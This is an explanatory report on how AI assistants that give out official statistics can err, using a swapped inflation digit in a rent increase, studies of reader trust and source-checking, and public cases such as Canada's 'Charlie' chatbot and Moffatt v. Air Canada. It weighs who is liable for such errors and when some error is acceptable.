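### From two swapped digits to a higher rent

Suppose a tenant pays 1,200 a month, and the lease lets the landlord raise the rent once a year by the official inflation rate. The statistical office's table gives that rate as 2.3%. The landlord asks the office's AI assistant, which swaps the digits and answers 3.2%.

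| | Published rate (2.3%) | Assistant's rate (3.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly increase | 27.60 | 38.40 |
| New monthly rent | 1,227.60 | 1,238.40 |

The tenant pays 10.80 a month too much, or 129.60 a year. The next increase applies to the inflated rent, so the overcharge continues unless someone corrects it. If the rent rises by 2% in each of the following four years, the tenant overpays by about 674 over five years.

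The landlord trusts the wrong figure because it comes from the statistical office and 3.2% is an ordinary rate of inflation. An answer of 32% would probably do no harm, since nobody would believe it.

In this example, the person who loses money never used the assistant. If the digits were swapped the other way, the landlord would lose instead. Pensions, wages and maintenance payments can also depend on an inflation rate, so one wrong answer may affect people on either side of many agreements.

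There is some evidence that people act on what AI tells them, at least about their health. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI* (Gerard, 2026) quotes an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on a Gallup survey suggesting that as many as 14 million Americans may have cancelled a visit to a healthcare provider within a month because of information from AI tools. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, so the figure is not an estimate of how many people were harmed.

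### When other people repeat the figure

A wrong figure starts to affect public debate when someone repeats it. Suppose a central bank aims for 2% inflation and the official rate is 2.3%, which is close to the target. A journalist whose assistant gives the rate as 3.2%, well above the target, might report that the bank is failing. The harm to each reader is very small, but many may draw the wrong conclusion about the economy, and others will quote the article without knowing where its figure came from.

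The OECD wrote in 2026 that a growing share of citizens, journalists and policymakers get official statistics through chatbots. It warned that the chatbots' answers can leave out a figure's reference period or revision footnote.

A model that relies on its training data or an old news story could go on giving a wrong figure after the statistical office has withdrawn it. The OECD cites a 2025 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. The study covered academic papers rather than official statistics, and an assistant connected to the office's database would do better.

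Errors on the web can also end up back in assistants' answers. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal web page and found mainstream assistants repeating it as fact within a day. That was a deliberate test, but an article with a wrong inflation rate could enter search results in the same way.

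### Whether readers notice

Readers seem to be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg, and the wrong physics answer was 8 instead of 2.

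Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of the correct answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63, a statistically significant but tiny difference. They trusted the medical answers less than the others, whether or not the answers were right.

The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing at stake, so people with a real problem might check the answers more carefully. On the other hand, a reader can redo the physics calculation from the information in the answer, but can't work out by reasoning alone whether inflation was 2.3% or 3.2%.

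*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that participants who saw an answer to a difficult question without sources or an explanation agreed with it 67% of the time when it was right and 78% when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer, and they warn that this choice probably explains the preference for wrong answers. The result may still apply to official statistics, because most people couldn't state last quarter's regional unemployment rate either.

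Missing context may be harder to notice than a wrong statement. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's written reasoning and found that participants were worst at detecting omissions. Participants who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as those who read reasoning without errors. If this carries over to statistics, few readers will notice when an answer leaves out the word "provisional" from an unemployment rate.

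### How often people check the source

Many assistants link to their sources so that readers can check an answer. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

Studies that record people's behaviour find much less checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 American adults. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people put their own questions to a chatbot. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems.

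| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to a page with an AI summary that led to a click on a cited source | About 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations where the participant used the mouse to check one | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | References clicked, for the system with the most clicks | About 12% |

*Show me the evidence* (2026) gives a range of 10% to 28% for rates of checking in earlier research. The percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because some are shares of people and others are shares of answers. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of participants who saw citations checked at least one, although they checked fewer than 10% of the answers.

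The 1% figure comes from the most realistic setting, but it probably understates how often people check what matters to them. Google shows its summaries whether or not people want them, many searches are trivial, and Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks only on the first three cited links. The students, however, rarely opened a reference even though they were told to judge accuracy.

Readers who open the source may still miss the error. If 10% of people who receive a wrong figure open the source and half of them spot the mistake, 95% of recipients still don't know the figure is wrong. Half may be optimistic for misattributed figures, since participants in the basketball experiment by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues were no better at finding them when they could inspect references.

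Citations can make a wrong answer more convincing. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were links chosen at random from other people's questions. Relevant citations raised trust more than random ones, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but this may be because people check when they are already suspicious.

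An official name seems to have a similar effect. In early tests of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care (Government Digital Service, 2024). Others thought answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, or thought they could spot any mistakes (Government Digital Service, *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat*, 2024).

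The developers found that neither a warning on the start page nor a separate page before the chat worked well enough, so they replaced them with a series of short messages that users had to acknowledge. Afterwards, just under 80% of research participants understood that the assistant could give inaccurate information. This was a large improvement, although the earlier tests had worded the question differently.

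### When the error comes to light

An undetected error harms the person who acts on it but leaves the office's reputation intact. Trust suffers once people find out. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rated an answer and then learned whether it was correct. Among those who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 points if it was right. Trust fell further when a wrong answer had been labelled high confidence.

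A statistical office's logo might work like a label of high confidence. If so, an error under that logo would do more damage than the same error from an unknown chatbot. But nobody in the experiment saw an official brand, and the researchers measured trust only once, immediately after the news. People may forgive a single mistake by an office they have relied on for years.

The OECD says there is no clear empirical answer yet on how trust in official statistics changes when people get them through AI. Assistants might increase trust by making statistics easier to understand and use, or reduce it by separating figures from the institution that produced them. A reader who doesn't know that a figure came from a statistical office has no reason to blame the office if the figure is wrong, but also has no reason to trust a correct figure more than one from any other source.

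### What went wrong in public cases

Critics of government chatbots often point to Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot for tax questions. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) describes a test of six questions, two each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI tools got five right.

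The version of Charlie that the auditors tested was rule-based, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), so this wasn't a case of a language model misreading a figure. Auditor General Karen Hogan told a parliamentary committee that Charlie contained only general information about personal income tax, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Such a chatbot could be expected to answer the two questions on individual taxes and fail the other four. That matches Charlie's score, although the audit doesn't break the result down by topic.

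The agency replaced this version with a generative one in November 2025. It planned to expand the chatbot's coverage from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000, according to Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The wider coverage should fill many gaps, but a generative model can also make the errors described in earlier sections. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the agency measured accuracy of about 90% before release, but that the agency says it can't confirm the rate in real use without reviewing every interaction. It could, however, estimate the rate from a random sample of 1,000 conversations, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

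In a second well-known case, the Guardian reported in 2026 that Google's AI summaries gave misleading "normal" ranges for liver blood tests. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, the newspaper described "masses of numbers, little context" and no allowance for a patient's sex or ethnicity. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, warned that the ranges could differ drastically from what is actually normal, so someone with serious liver disease might think they were healthy.

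Lost context was clearly part of the problem. A representative of the charity told The Independent that readers could easily miss that the numbers might not apply to their test, and that the summaries lacked a warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. It is less clear whether Google's model also changed any numbers, because none of these accounts compares the summary with the pages it drew on. Google removed the summaries for two of the searches. Its spokesperson, quoted by the diabetes charity DRWF, said the company makes broad improvements when summaries "miss some context". The reports describe a risk to patients but don't identify anyone harmed by the summaries.

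Other cases involved wrong legal advice or disputed sources rather than misread figures. Einarsson and colleagues cite New York City's chatbot for businesses, which told firms to break the law. They tested an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union, before its relaunch for the August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. Experts reviewed 187 answers that the system had written from web searches and objected to at least one source in 65 of them (35%), usually because they considered it untrustworthy or irrelevant.

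The Icelandic result shows how a public body could appear to endorse bad sources. Adding a list of trusted websites to the model's instructions raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to just 21%. When the system used the service's own archive instead, the experts raised far fewer objections, all of them about outdated material. The archive dated from 2011 to 2013 and often didn't cover the question, in which case the model declined to answer.

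None of these assistants belonged to a statistical office. Neither the OECD's article nor any of the evaluations of statistical assistants described earlier reports anyone being harmed by one. This lack of reported harm is only weak evidence that such assistants are safe, because most are still prototypes and small losses are hard to trace. A tenant who pays 10.80 too much each month may never learn that the landlord's figure was wrong, or that it came from an assistant.

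### Who answers for the error

The best-known legal decision on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't give this discount after travel. When the passenger applied, Air Canada refused to pay.

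Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the argument that the passenger should have followed the link, because customers have no reason to think that one part of a company's website is more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

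This reasoning is awkward for public bodies that rely on users to check answers. GOV.UK Chat encourages users to verify answers on the linked pages, according to its official record from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The service does warn users about errors, which might make a court less likely to find that relying on an unchecked answer was reasonable. But few users open the links, so the warning may protect the government more than it protects them.

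The tenant would also have a harder case than the airline passenger. The tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, under which the passenger had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Tribunal decisions like this one don't bind courts, even in British Columbia, and a court might not find that an office owes such a duty to everyone who uses its free statistics. The tenant also didn't rely on the assistant, because the landlord asked the question. A simpler remedy is to show the landlord the published table, since the lease refers to the official rate, not the assistant's figure.

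Cruz Degante (2026), in *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration*, explains that Mexican law makes public administrations liable for misinforming citizens about fees and requirements. The assistant he built for the state of Tlaxcala answers most questions with fixed templates. When a language model writes the answer, a program checks that every fee appears in the retrieved record, though it can't catch misattributed fees. Two analysts who had not worked on the system audited 40 model-written answers and found no invented amounts. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be as high as 8.8%.

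The fourth of the UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics says that statistical agencies "are entitled to comment on erroneous interpretation and misuse of statistics". This gives them a right to comment, but not a duty. An agency can use that right when a minister misquotes the unemployment rate in public, but not when ChatGPT gives a wrong answer in a private conversation that the agency never sees. The OECD proposes that agencies monitor how AI systems reformulate their statistics, which would at least let them find common errors.

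If the office's own assistant gives a wrong answer, the office has made the mistake. Statistics Canada corrected its maple harvest figure with a notice on the page where readers had found the original. A chat answer has no such page, so an office would need to keep a record of its answers and find a way to reach the people who received them. Wrong answers from human agents can also go uncorrected. The auditors found one case where the Canada Revenue Agency's own reviewers knew an agent had given a caller wrong information, but nobody had corrected it.

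Guidance for statisticians is still developing. Choi and colleagues warn that generative AI could seriously undermine the accuracy, impartiality and trust that the UN principles call for. In Britain, the Government Statistical Service set up a steering group on AI at the start of 2026. In *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics*, Lester describes a related group that is collecting case studies, organising seminars and reviewing existing guidance. These plans are for statisticians who use AI, and they don't establish who must correct a wrong answer given to a member of the public.

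### The case for accepting some error

An assistant that makes mistakes may still be better than the alternatives. Many people can't find or interpret a statistical table, so they get no figure if tables are the only option. People have the same trouble with government websites. When the Government Digital Service (2026) launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026, it presented the assistant as an alternative to searching 80,000 pages of guidance.

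Human staff are also hard to reach and often make mistakes. In the year to March 2025, callers to the Canada Revenue Agency waited an average of 31 minutes to speak to an agent, and the phone system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent. Auditors who got through with general questions received accurate answers 17% of the time on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes. Medicine Hat News' *Secretary of State for CRA pushes back against auditor general’s findings* (2025) reports that Wayne Long, the minister responsible for the agency, disputed the findings.

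Hogan told a second committee hearing that Charlie's score of two out of six was better than people could expect from calling with a general question, according to openparliament.ca. That is true for individual taxes, but the agents did better than Charlie's 33% on the other two topics, and six questions are too few for a reliable comparison. Agents also did much better than 17% when callers asked about their own accounts, accurately answering 93% of such individual tax questions in a sample of recorded calls.

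Whatever statistical offices do, people will ask general chatbots for official figures, and the IMF's test of growth rates showed that these chatbots often get them wrong. An office therefore needs to know whether its own assistant would do better. The Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% during development and is higher than that of widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. In the Canadian test, however, the general tools easily beat the official one.

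Suppose 1,000 people want an official figure. If the office offers only tables, perhaps 300 read the table and 3% of them copy the wrong cell, while 700 ask a general chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time. If the office launches an assistant with an error rate of 2%, perhaps 800 people use it and 200 still ask the general chatbot:

| | Tables only | With the office's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures from reading tables | 9 | 0 |
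| Wrong figures from a general chatbot | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong figures from the office's assistant | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 79 | 36 |

These numbers are made up, but they show why an office and the public may judge the same assistant differently. The assistant cuts the number of people with a wrong figure by more than half. It also creates 16 wrong answers under the office's own name, where there were none before, so an office that cares only about avoiding blame would not launch it.

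An office that asks for clarification whenever a question is ambiguous will make fewer mistakes but also help fewer people. In Tlaxcala, more than half the people who received a menu for clarifying their question left without choosing an option. Some may have found what they needed elsewhere, but others probably gave up.

Accepting errors is easiest to justify when the likely loss is small and the alternative is no answer or a worse one. It is much harder to justify for the inflation rate used to set rents, because many people rely on the same number and a program can easily copy it. An office could use a fixed template for a few dozen figures like this one and use a language model to help with the rest.
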